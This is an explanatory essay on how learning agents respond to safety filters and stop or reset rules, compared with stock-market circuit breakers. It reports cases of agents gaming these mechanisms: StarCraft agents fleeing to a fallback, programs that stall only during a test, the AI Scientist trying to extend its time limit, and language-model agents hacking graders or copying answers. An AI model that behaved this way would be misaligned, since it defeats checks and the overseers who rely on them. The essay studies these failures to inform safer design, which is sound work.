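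*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposes a different penalty. When the filter intervenes, the fallback takes over the real robot, but the learner's record of the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The agent receives no reward for anything the fallback achieves afterwards. For the delivery robot described earlier, the fast route's average reward would be 5.6 instead of 9.6, which is below the careful route's 7, even though the penalty is only 1.

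Their filter compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of handing over. It intervenes when

risk(proposed action) − risk(fallback) > η

where risk is the estimated chance of an eventual failure and η is a small threshold. If the proposed action carries a 31% risk and the fallback a 30% risk, the filter stays out of the way, because taking over would hardly help. A filter that looked only at the 31% would intervene for almost no benefit.

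Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy is almost as safe without the filter as the fallback controller. In the ideal case, with an accurate risk estimate and η at zero, the difference is at most

ε / (size of the penalty)

where ε is the amount by which the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in training. This guarantee requires very good training. If the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A policy that falls short by 1 point, or 1% of that maximum, gets no useful guarantee from a penalty of 1, because the formula then allows failure with certainty. A penalty of 10 would reduce the allowance to 10 percentage points, but the agent may give up more reward to stay clear of the filter.

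The result also requires that the agent always have some action that doesn't trigger the filter. Otherwise even a perfectly trained policy may lead to an intervention. For example, a route might earn 10 points before reaching a place where every action triggers the filter. With a penalty of 1, that route is worth 9 points, more than a safe route worth 7.

This condition appears to have mattered in one of their experiments. A simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. With a simple filter that predicted the height after the next action, the robot stayed within the range throughout training, but it was consistently unsafe without the filter. By the time the filter intervened, the robot probably had no actions left that would avoid an intervention. Policies trained with filters that planned several steps ahead were safe without them. An agent can therefore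 complete training without violations and still not have learned to be safe, even if interventions are penalized.

### Removing the filter gradually

Some designers want a filter only for the early stages of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests two ways to remove it. Its shield takes unsafe actions off the list before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes an unsafe action for the shield to override. The agents moved around six small grid worlds that they could only partly see, and had to avoid hazards such as traps and collisions.

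In one version, Carr and colleagues switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. In another, they applied it with a probability that started at 1 and slowly fell to 0. The agents kept learning in both. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
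|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Gradual removal works because the agent can learn a lot from a small chance of an accident. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and the shield is off 5% of the time, an action that leads straight to a collision loses 50 points on average. An ordinary move in these worlds typically loses 1 point, so the agent has a strong incentive to give up the dangerous action while the shield still prevents most accidents.

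The agents had 27 accidents during training, which would be too many if each one destroyed a robot or injured someone. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield where violations are unfortunate but not critical to safety. Gadipudi's artificial near-collisions avoid real accidents, but they require a filter that works well in situations it normally prevents.

### When reliance does no harm

Many filters are permanent, and their designers want the policy to use them. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes its filter as a "hard safety floor" that the policy can use. The policies in the paper perform balancing tasks and control flying robots. Each policy chooses an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication and computing but leave more time for something to go wrong. If the filter predicts that the system will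 leave its safe range, a simple fallback controller takes over and updates at the shortest interval.

On the pendulum, the best policies waited about 0.4 seconds between updates, twice as long as a standard method that calculates a safe waiting time. They let the pendulum swing much further but kept it upright. The best policies rarely triggered the filter on any of the tasks. Haroon and colleagues also trained policies without the filter, and these waited less time between updates, which shows that the filter helped during training. This comparison does not test whether the policies trained with the filter depend on it, because it does not show what they would do if the filter were removed.

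The risk from relying on a permanent filter is roughly

accident rate = (how often the policy needs a rescue) × (how often the rescue fails)

Gadipudi's SAC policy would collide in 98% of episodes on its own. With a filter that failed in one episode in 100, it would collide in about one episode in 100. With the same filter, a policy that needed intervention in only 1% of episodes would collide in about one in 10,000. Depending on the filter is harmless if its interventions almost never fail and the fallback performs the task well enough, but it increases the damage from any weakness in the filter.

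The formula assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but they may not be. In a cart-pole task, where a moving cart balances a pole, Haroon's policy triggered the filter on 0.04% of steps under normal conditions. The rate rose to 14% when the mass was reduced by 30% without updating the policy or the filter. Every episode still ran to the end. But the filter used the same wrong mass as the policy, so a larger error could have made it unreliable just when the policy relied on it most. Training on a range of masses removed this sensitivity to mass with almost no drawback.

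A policy can also fail because someone adds a filter it has never encountered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They placed an obstacle in the arm's direct path. The arm hit it in every trial without a filter and in none with one, but one model's success at putting a sponge in a basket fell from 30% to 5% when the filter was added. The filter pushed the arm into positions absent from the human demonstrations the model had learned from, and the model could not recover.

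Demonstrations that took varied routes to the goal raised the success rate with the filter to 65%, and demonstrations of how to get around obstacles raised it to 75%. The arm still needed the filter in both cases. Without it, the arm trained on varied routes avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of trials and unfamiliar ones in 50%, and the arm trained on getting around obstacles did so in 65% and 35%. These models had not trained with a filter, so the drop in safety without it is not a learned dependence but a result of their never having learned to act safely.

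### Opponents who might exploit an override

A permanent filter can create a weakness if someone else can trigger it. If a robot always brakes when a person steps close, anyone can stop it by doing so. *Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, examines this kind of problem in a game between two four-legged robots on a small field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

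Robots that trained and played with the safety filter won 76.5% of their games against opponents from a pool of nine training methods. The strongest opponent's win rate against them was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points higher against robots trained by other methods. Adding the same filter to those other robots after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. They kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter's constant corrections disrupted their play.

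These results show that a robot can learn to compete well with its filter in place. They are weaker evidence that opponents can't exploit the overrides, because no opponent in the pool trained specifically to provoke them. An opponent that trained against one fixed robot might find a weakness that the pool missed, so 11 points is a minimum. In tests on a real robot, a human opponent lost seven of ten rounds in each role, but a person has little time in ten rounds to learn what makes the robot brake.

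The filter was also imperfect, so the proof for perfect filters does not cover these robots. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports that the filter-trained robots committed a safety violation in 10% of cases in the simulated games, although the filter was on throughout.

### Does any policy seek its trigger?

None of these seven studies shows a policy that steers toward its trigger. Most did not look for one, but Hamilton and colleagues' data allow a rough check. In 2D docking with an explicit simplex filter, policies trained without a filter triggered it on 60% of steps, while policies trained with the filter and no penalty triggered it on 69%. If the filter-trained policies had learned to trigger it on purpose, the gap should have been larger. Their episodes were also shorter, so they triggered the filter fewer times per episode (242, against 269 for the policies trained without one).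 Differences of this size could easily come from the random seeds.

A policy can trigger its filter constantly without benefiting. In the same task, PPO policies that learned from the filter's recorded actions triggered it on nearly every step, so the fallback flew the spacecraft the whole way, and they never docked. Haroon and colleagues saw some policies trigger the filter repeatedly when the reward for long waits was very high, but the policies' rewards fell when this happened. The cause was probably unstable learning, because another algorithm never triggered the filter on the same tasks.

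A variation on Haroon's pendulum task comes closest to showing a policy that benefits from triggering its safety filter. The policy had to wait about 0.4 seconds between updates, too long for a simple controller to keep the pendulum up. The fallback could update every 0.05 seconds, and the policy triggered it on 81% of steps, despite a penalty of 100 each time. Triggering the filter gave the policy access to faster control than its own. But the policy may have had no action that would avoid the trigger, in which case it would have triggered the filter just as often even if doing so had no benefit.

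To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to move the threshold in a task where the policy can easily avoid the trigger but the fallback does something valuable that the policy can't. Most of these experiments give the agent little reason to trigger the fallback deliberately, because the fallback is worse at the task or an intervention carries a penalty.

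## Case reports of agents gaming stop, reset and termination rules

Most of the fallbacks in the training experiments were worse at the task than the agents they protected, but the fallback was better in an early experiment with StarCraft II, a computer war game. A separate reinforcement learning agent controlled each unit in a small army, and together the agents had to defeat an enemy army. They had control only while their units were inside a certain area. Outside it, the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over.

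Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, describes the experiment in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Rewards were going up, so the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area and let the built-in AI fight for them.

This is the clearest known case of an agent steering toward a trigger in order to use the fallback. The delivery robot had a similar incentive, except that it preferred not to need rescue. Suppose the reward for a win is 1, the built-in AI wins 70% of battles, and agents early in training win 10%. Leaving the area then raises their average reward from 0.1 to 0.7, so a penalty for leaving would have to exceed 0.6 to keep them inside. Once they could win 60% of battles themselves, a penalty just above 0.1 would be enough. But agents that always leave get no practice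 at fighting, so they may never reach that level. Instead of adding a penalty, the researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over, which removed the reason to leave.

An agent can also seek a reset. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues described an agent that played the Atari game Road Runner and died on purpose to replay an easier level. The agent lost less by dying than it would have by leaving the easy points behind, and the same comparison can lead an agent to end an episode early.

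Other agents have put off the end of a race or a fight because they could keep earning the same rewards until then. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. In another StarCraft II experiment, agents earned reward for damaging the enemy, and some enemy units had shields that recovered over time. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

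### A simulated worker who kept stopping a robot

A simulated factory worker learned to stop a robot repeatedly by stepping close to it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained the worker to provoke collisions because each one might expose a flaw in the mobile robot, which carries parts around a factory. The robot's normal controller predicts where people will walk and steers around them. As a backup, a laser scanner triggers an emergency stop if it detects anything in a zone around the robot, which reached 1.25 or 2 metres in the tests.

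At each step, the worker received:

- 100 to 200 points for a collision, depending on how fast both were moving
- e^(−d) points if the robot was moving but not touching the worker, where d is the distance between them in metres
- nothing if the robot was standing still

An attempt ended when the worker caused a dangerous collision, when the robot reached its destination, or after 30 seconds.

The worker often learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger the emergency stop, step out of the zone so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. It earned about 0.29 points per step at 1.25 metres from the moving robot. Without discounting, it would need roughly 350 such steps to match the smallest reward for a collision. But a collision ended the attempt, and the scanner made one hard to cause, so collecting many small rewards could be the better strategy.

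Huck and colleagues first added another stopping rule, which ended the attempt if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for long without a collision. This reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, perhaps because a worker who keeps stepping in and out never stays for long. They then changed the reward so that the worker received only the highest risk score it had reached at any step, given at the end of the attempt. If a near miss scores 0.5, ten near misses give 5 points under the old reward and 0.5 under the new one, so repeating them no longer increases the reward. They found no further cases of the behaviour. The worker also became better at its intended task of causing collisions, outperforming random movement in 24 of 27 test configurations, compared with 19 under the old reward.

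The computing times roughly indicate how much the emergency stop contributed to the problem. In the three scenarios without a laser scanner, the new reward cut the average computing time by 19% to 29%. With a scanner, it cut the time by 42% to 61% in five of six configurations and by 19% in the sixth. The worker therefore seems to have wasted time near the robot even when there was no scanner to set off, but more when there was one.

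It is less clear that the worker was steering toward the trigger. It earned no reward while the robot stood still, and it walked away to get the robot moving again. It may have set off the stop only as a side effect of getting close to a moving robot. But each stop also prolonged the attempt, which ended when the robot arrived. Huck and colleagues could have separated these explanations by counting how often the worker entered the same zone with the scanner switched off, but they report no such count.

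### Staying clear of a rule, or changing it

In 2013, Tom Murphy's game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Tetris ends when the pile of blocks reaches the top of the screen, which can't happen while the game is paused. The program stayed below this threshold without lowering the pile.

Dharna and colleagues retell a similar case from an earlier collection, attributing it to Wilke and colleagues (2001). In that experiment, self-copying computer programs mutated as they copied themselves, and the researchers wanted to prevent any mutation that made copying faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population began to rise anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test.

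The avoidance was detectable because the copying rate outside the test kept rising even though the test found no fast mutants. Only the fast mutants that happened to stall during the test survived and left descendants, so the programs didn't need to understand the rule or plan a way around it.

Language models can also try to change a stopping rule directly. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose and run machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run of its code. In one case its experiments took too long, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Its developers found such attempts easy to spot and prevent. Dharna and colleagues warn more generally that systems under strong optimisation may learn to interfere with the oversight meant to constrain them.

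One case in the collection involved no reset rule, so the agent was not gaming one, although its behavior looks similar. Simulated humanoid robots usually learn to walk under a rule that restarts the attempt if the torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what other ways of moving their algorithm would find. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The algorithm was designed to find as many different gaits as possible, including ones with little foot contact, so this was an intended kind of result. It suggests that the upright walking seen in such tasks depends on the reset rule as well as on the reward.

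| Case | What the rule did | How the agent responded | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Gave control to the built-in AI outside a boundary | Steered toward the boundary and relied on the fallback | Limit of the training software |
| Road Runner | Let the agent replay a level after dying | Steered toward the reset | Game rule |
| Factory robot | Stopped the robot when something came close | Set off the stop repeatedly, perhaps as a by-product | Safety trigger |
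| Tetris | Ended the game when the pile reached the top | Avoided the ending without playing better | Game rule |
| Self-copying programs | Removed mutants that copied themselves faster | Avoided removal without becoming slower | Experimental control |
| AI Scientist | Stopped code after two hours | Tried to extend the limit | Time limit |

Of these cases, only the factory robot's emergency stop was meant to prevent injury, and the agent that triggered it was not the machine it stopped. The StarCraft boundary had no safety purpose, but it handed over control much as a safety filter does. A rule's effect on reward is more useful than its purpose for predicting how an agent will respond. However, safety engineers usually test their triggers more carefully than game programmers test a boundary, so exploits of safety triggers may be harder to find.

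### Shortcuts taken by language-model agents

Most research on reward hacking by language-model agents concerns how they obtain a good score, not how they respond to a stopping rule. The agents work on tasks such as fixing software or analysing data, and a program then grades the result. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected 456 records of such work from three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each record and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). In one case, an agent asked to match customer records copied the answers from a public website.

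The 69% figure does not mean that agents cheat on 69% of tasks. Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs, but they don't describe choosing the 456 at random. They required complete records, and they included both runs in which someone had deliberately elicited an exploit and runs in which one arose naturally. Of the 456 records, 383 came from checks that the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, had run on their own tasks.

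The other two benchmarks show how much the selection could matter. Of their 31,482 runs, 73 were in the sample, and 62 of those 73 (85%) involved reward hacking. Based on the sample alone, the rate across all the runs could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the unsampled runs involved hacking, to almost 100%, if all of them did.

The count also includes failed attempts, some of which relied on weaknesses that the grading program didn't have. Counting them is reasonable for a study of what agents try to do, but it makes the figure a poor measure of how many scores are wrong.

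Some grading programs have a flaw related to stopping rules: they pass a run that crashes or runs out of time when they should fail it. An agent could then gain by causing the failure. Zheng and colleagues group this flaw with skipped tests and malformed output. Of 110 exploits that began with one weakness and ended with another, at least 34 ended with a flaw in this category. They do not report how many of those agents caused a crash or timeout on purpose. The other exploits mainly involved access to hidden answers, control over files that the grading program trusted, or results that passed the tests without doing the intended work.

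#### More shortcuts on harder tasks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid the sampling problem in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the shortcuts themselves. They gave language models text-based games to play and a set of files, some of which contained the solution to the game while others revealed a bug in its code. The software automatically recorded whether a model used one of these shortcuts, so nobody had to judge its behaviour afterwards.

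In one experiment, five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. For most models and puzzles, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily as the puzzle got harder. With only ten runs per level, a hack rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a difference between two neighbouring levels means little for any one model. But chance is unlikely to explain the same trend across most of the models.

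The trend fits the idea that models take shortcuts more often when they gain more from them. A shortcut that always works adds only 10 percentage points for a model that wins 90% of games honestly, but 80 for one that wins 20%. The StarCraft agents were in the weaker model's position when they were still bad at fighting. Another possible explanation is that a model stuck on a hard puzzle spends longer looking around and finds more of the planted files. Zheng and colleagues found that the typical first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, after some legitimate work, which fits either explanation.

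Roth and colleagues made one of the three puzzles, the word game Wordle, harder by reducing the number of guesses before the game ended. Rising hack rates in Wordle could therefore reflect pressure from an approaching stop. But they made the other two puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling more tiles, so the general trend does not depend on a closer stop. Even in Wordle, the models took a shortcut to the answer and did not tamper with the stopping rule.

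In a larger comparison of 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for a shortcut that involved tampering with an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for bugs in the games. These rates have a known denominator, unlike the 69%, but they apply only to environments where the designers had planted a shortcut, and they depend on how well the designers hid it. The standard instructions also didn't forbid models to read other files, so some of what counted as hacking may have been curiosity. Explicitly telling the models not to hack lowered the rates, but not to zero. In a separate test with ten games in a row, models that had hacked once almost always did it again, which makes accident a less likely explanation.

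### What a collection of stories can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that agents never behave in a certain way. The StarCraft agents, for example, prove that a learning system can seek out its fallback. Engineers can also use a case to identify a mechanism and test it. When Huck and colleagues saw what the worker was doing, they could work out which part of the reward encouraged it and check whether changing that part stopped it.

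Case reports cannot show how often agents exploit these rules, because nobody counts the occasions when nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for cases in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially in ways that might seem unsafe. They also approached people who had told them such stories before. The resulting 26 cases represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 had not appeared in print in the same detail. An agent tried to exploit or change a rule that stopped a run or handed over control in only two of the 26, the StarCraft boundary and the AI Scientist. Because that proportion depends on which stories researchers remember and share, it cannot be used as a rate.

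Selective reporting can make the rarer response look more common. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents trained with a fallback, 50 learn to seek it out and 100 come to depend on it. Researchers report half of the first group, because those cases are funny or alarming, and one in 50 of the second. Someone collecting these reports would find 25 cases of seeking the fallback and two of dependence, although dependence was twice as common. Designers also have no story to tell about an agent that responds to a trigger by becoming safer. Dependence usually stays hidden until someone switches the filter off, so it appears mainly in experiments designed to look for it.

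Stories can also become more striking as people retell them. In 2023, news reports said that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had hired a person to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had claimed to have a vision impairment. According to the evaluators' own record, researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account, and carried out the model's instructions by hand, though the model did come up with the lie. Dharna and colleagues reduce this problem by using first-hand accounts where they can, but some of these describe events from years earlier. The StarCraft experiments date from 2019 or before, and Foerster's account gives no figures for how often the agents left the area.

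Some biases make exploitation look less common than it is. Researchers often fix an exploit, train the agent again and publish only the final result. Others never notice the exploit. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the agent's record of its work and the final score, and asked it to identify reward hacking. It missed 65% of the cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the agents that had not hacked their reward. The StarCraft team found their exploit only by watching the battles, because the rewards had risen just as they would have if the agents had learned to fight.

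## What the evidence says about designing a trigger

The StarCraft team stopped its agents from running to the boundary by changing who took control there, and Huck and colleagues stopped their simulated worker from exploiting a weakness by changing its reward. Both teams made these changes after their agents had found the weakness. Someone designing a trigger has to make the same kinds of choices in advance, mostly on evidence from theory or other settings.

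### What to measure

Nearly all market triggers are based on price. In *Circuit Breakers*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed 44 trading venues in 2016, and all 47 mechanisms they found on stock markets fired when a price crossed a threshold. Lera and colleagues argue that volatility would be a better trigger.

Their model starts from f, the (logarithmic) price a share would have without a halt rule. Traders who think a halt may come expect f to keep changing while they cannot trade, and that expectation affects what they will pay now. To a first approximation, the actual price is

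s = f + γ × p × m

where p is the chance of a halt before the close, m is the expected change in f during the halt, and γ measures how strongly traders respond. In a falling market m is negative, so the threat of a halt lowers the price.

Suppose γ is 1 and traders expect f to fall 1% during a halt. Bad news lowers f by 1%, which brings the price closer to the threshold and raises p from 20% to 70%. The discount grows from 0.2% to 0.7%, so the price falls 1.5%. If the trigger measured volatility instead, the fall in f would not by itself change p, so the discount would stay at 0.2% and the price would fall only 1%.

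*Understanding Asset Price Dynamics in the Presence of Option Hedging, Circuit Breakers* (Ulmann, 2021) simulates the problem with price triggers. When traders respond strongly, the price reaches a 7% threshold about 30% of the way through the day, compared with about 80% without the circuit breaker.

The argument for a volatility trigger is much less secure than the diagnosis. Lera and colleagues derive it only to first order, and they point out that volatility usually rises when prices fall, so p could depend on the price after all. The model also keeps the volatility of f constant, so it has no bursts of volatility that the new trigger could detect. Traders could also anticipate a volatility threshold, and if they hurry to sell as volatility approaches it, their selling raises volatility further. Lera and colleagues describe the proposal as "first steps" and do not test it on market data.

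Another option is to measure whether the market is still working. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by Madhavan to tie the trigger to trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices, because a large price change may just reflect news. Hui Chen, interviewed in Vereckey's article, gives similar advice, and saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the halts of March 2020. But some of these measures may be cheap to manipulate. A dealer in a thinly traded stock can widen the price gap by withdrawing orders, without trading.

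### Whether to keep the threshold secret

Subrahmanyam (1995), in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*, argues that a halt is less likely to draw prices towards its trigger if officials decide when to call it, or if the rule is partly random. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading*, considers the opposite behaviour, in which informed traders hold back, and makes a similar recommendation because they have less reason to do so if they cannot predict the halt.

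Randomness does not weaken every trader's incentive to hurry, though. Suppose an index is equally likely to rise or fall by half a percentage point at each step, and traders look one step ahead. One exchange halts trading at a 7% fall. Another secretly picks a threshold between 6% and 8% each morning, with every value equally likely.

| Fall so far | Chance that the next step causes a halt, fixed threshold | Chance with a random threshold, if trading is still open |
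|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 6.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 7% | Already halted | 25% |
| 7.5% | Already halted | 50% |

The random rule delays some selling and brings other selling forward. A trader who sells once the chance of a halt passes 30% would sell at 6.5% under the fixed rule and at 7.5% under the random one. A more anxious trader, who sells once the chance passes 10%, would also sell at 6.5% under the fixed rule, but at 6% under the random one.

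Field evidence gives little support for secrecy. In Clapham's study of European interruptions, trading slowed near the threshold whether or not the exchange had disclosed it. Of the venues in the 2016 survey that answered the question, 92% published everything about their thresholds. Those that withheld something feared that traders would set off interruptions on purpose, but their fear doesn't show that this is common. Random timing is more popular than secrecy, with 11 of 17 volatility interruptions ending at a random moment, but Subrahmanyam's argument concerns when an interruption starts.

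#### Letting officials decide

Officials deciding whether to halt trading can consider more than the price. *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003) compared halts called by Spain's market regulator with automatic daily price limits on the same exchange. Volatility stayed level after the regulator's halts but rose after a stock hit its limit. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed after halts and widened after stocks hit their lower limits.

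These results favour discretion, but the halted companies were larger and traded more actively, and the regulator usually announced a reason for the halt. The announcement may have helped more than the discretion did. Kim and colleagues also cite a 1990 experiment by Coursey and Dyl in which prices adjusted to news fastest with no intervention, more slowly with price limits, and slowest with halts. Neither study tests whether discretion stops people from rushing to trade before a halt.

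Discretion also allows other interests to influence the decision. Zechman reports in *Why can't I trade?* that American exchanges' halts in single stocks reflect the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as their stated aims. Even a rule with a numerical threshold may leave room for judgement. Ulmann describes the first day of bitcoin futures on the Cboe Futures Exchange in December 2017, when the price rose 10% within about five minutes. Staff let trading continue because the market was orderly, and halted it about two and a half hours later. A robot's filter must act too quickly for people to make such a decision.

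#### Secrecy against a learner

A person might see a handful of market-wide halts in a career, but a policy in training can trigger its filter thousands of times. If a fixed threshold lies between 0 and 100, each well-chosen trial can halve the range of possible values, so ten trials are enough to locate it to within 0.1.

An agent can learn how often a trigger with a random threshold fires at a given level, even though the threshold has no single location to find. After 10,000 approaches to that level, an estimate of the probability has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. An agent that maximises reward doesn't need the estimate, because its average reward already reflects how often the trigger fired.

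Safety also limits how much a designer can randomise a filter's trigger. If a robot needs one metre to stop, the filter can act at a random distance between 1 and 1.5 metres, but no closer. The randomness reduces performance on every approach, and the agent eventually adapts to it. It is safer to design a filter assuming that the agent will learn its threshold.

### Where to put thresholds, and how far apart

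China's two thresholds in 2016 were 5% and 7%, compared with 7%, 13% and 20% in the United States. Traders have most to fear from closure for the day, so the distance between the first halt and that closure matters more than the number of stages. The figures below for other countries come from the survey by Clapham and colleagues.

| Market in 2016 | First halt | Closure for the day | Distance between them |
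|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Peru (Lima) | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Israel (Tel Aviv) | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Egypt | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| South Korea | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| United States | 7% | 20% | 13 points |

Suppose trading resumes at the first threshold with half the day left. Under the random-price formula used earlier, the chance of falling another two points, which would close a market with China's spacing, is about 35% at a daily volatility of 3% and about 64% at 6%. The chance of falling another 13 points, which would close the market in New York, is negligible at 3% volatility and about 0.2% at 6%. A trader who sells once the chance of a closure passes 10% would therefore sell as soon as the market with China's spacing reopened, but would not have that reason to sell in New York.

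This is a good argument against putting a closure just beyond a pause. It explains what happened in China less well, because the market there had recently crashed and traders had never worked under the rule before. Wide spacing also has a drawback, since New York has no second pause until the index is down 13%.

A designer can also accept more frequent halts and make each one less harmful. Posner's *New Market-Wide Circuit-Breaker Proposal* describes the plan behind the current American rule. The plan lowered the thresholds, which had been 10%, 20% and 30%, and cut temporary halts to 15 minutes, when they had lasted 30 to 120. On the four days with halts in March 2020, the market fell more than 10% only on 16 March, so the old 10% threshold would probably have triggered fewer halts, but this doesn't show whether the extra halts helped.

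Chen recommends setting thresholds relative to a market's normal volatility, and making them wider in China than in the United States. For an index that typically moves 2% a day, a 5% threshold equals 2.5 days of typical movement. For one that typically moves 1% a day, a 7% threshold equals seven days. China's regulator set a tighter threshold than the United States has, although Chen considers China's market more volatile.

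#### Why old data can mislead

Chen and colleagues warn that if a regulator chooses a threshold by counting how often prices crossed it before the rule existed, the count can greatly underestimate how often prices will cross it under the rule.

Suppose that in ten years without a trading halt, an index fell 4% on 20 days and went on to fall 5% on eight of them. The regulator expects a halt set at 5% to trigger eight times a decade. Once the rule exists, fear of the halt makes 60% of the 4% falls reach 5%, up from 40%, so the halt triggers 12 times. If earlier selling also increases the number of days with a 4% fall from 20 to 25, it triggers 15 times. If traders instead hold back near the threshold, the regulator's estimate is too high rather than too low.

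The delivery robot shows how large this error can be when an agent optimises. A forecast based on its records from before it had a fallback would have been zero interventions, but with the fallback, the robot needed rescuing on 40% of trips.

Under European rules, trading venues should now recalibrate their thresholds regularly. According to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025), they should consider a security's liquidity, price level and volatility, and base changes on statistical evidence where possible. Data collected under one threshold describe behaviour under that threshold, so a designer who makes a large change needs to monitor the results and be ready to adjust it again. In a market, where a needless halt does harm, it is safer to start with a wide threshold and learn from there, while with a robot it is safer to start with a strict one.

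### Switching at once or gradually

A filter that hands over completely at a threshold gives the agent little information about how to avoid the next intervention. In June 2026, Cao and colleagues tested a gradual alternative called AutoSafe, which mixes the policy's action with the fallback's:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × fallback's action

The weight λ rises from 0 when the system is clearly safe to 1 at the safety boundary, where the fallback takes over completely. On the earlier bend, where the highest safe speed is 50 km/h, if the fallback would drive at 20 km/h and λ is 0.75, proposals of 60 and 90 km/h become 30 and 37.5 km/h. Both resulting speeds are safe, and the learner can tell them apart. The mixing also reduces random exploration near the boundary, because when λ is 0.75 only a quarter of the random variation in the proposal reaches the final speed.

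How sharply λ rises depends on a number k:

λ = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^k − 1)

where m is the remaining safety margin, from 1 (clearly safe) to 0 (at the boundary). With half the margin left, the fallback has 38% of the control if k is 1, and 8% if k is 5. With a tenth left, it has 85% or 60%.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a filter that switches abruptly on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each.

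| Task | Return, abrupt switch | Return, gradual | Violations, abrupt switch | Violations, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
| Walking on four legs | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The large advantage was on the quadrotor. The abrupt switch was slightly better at controlling glucose, and on the walking task, results varied between runs by much more than the averages differed.

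A further experiment helps explain the results. The fallback steered the cart toward the centre of its track, while the task was to balance the pole at the centre or at a point 10 or 20 centimetres from it. With an abrupt switch, interventions on the two off-centre tasks fell at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the agent's value estimates became much less accurate. With gradual mixing, the agent kept reducing its use of the fallback. Interventions can therefore stop falling because the agent has stopped learning, even if it gains nothing from being rescued.

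AutoSafe also gives the agent some control over its own safety mechanism, because the agent learns k in the same training that raises its reward. As the target moved further from the centre, the agent learned a higher k, which delayed the fallback's influence. Cao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the fallback was worse at the task. But a higher k is safe only if the monitor measures the margin correctly, since it removes the early correction that might have made up for a bad measurement.

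The compulsory takeover at the boundary seems important. AdaLam, another method in the comparison, also adjusts the mixture to improve performance but does not explicitly enforce safety. It averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor task, though the number varied enormously between runs. Cao and colleagues saw violations rise sharply as the fallback's weight fell.

Mixing two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an even mixture drives straight into it. The published results describe policies running with their fallback, so a falling λ does not show that the policy would be safe alone.

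### What an intervention should cost the agent

If an intervention doesn't lower the agent's reward, the agent has no reason to learn to do without it. In the docking experiments, penalizing interventions greatly reduced speeding when the filter was off. But a penalty can backfire if the agent can avoid the measurement without removing the hazard.

The delivery robot could also take a third route, through a courtyard with glass doors that its sensors do not detect. One trip in five ends in a collision with a door. The fallback never triggers there, and because the reward relies on the same sensors, the route appears to return 8. The careful route still returns 7, and the fast route with a perfect fallback returns 9.6 minus 0.4 times the penalty.

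| Penalty per intervention | Fast route | Courtyard | Careful route | Robot's choice | Trips with an intervention | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 8 | 7 | Fast | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8 | 7 | Fast | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8 | 7 | Courtyard | 0% | 20% |
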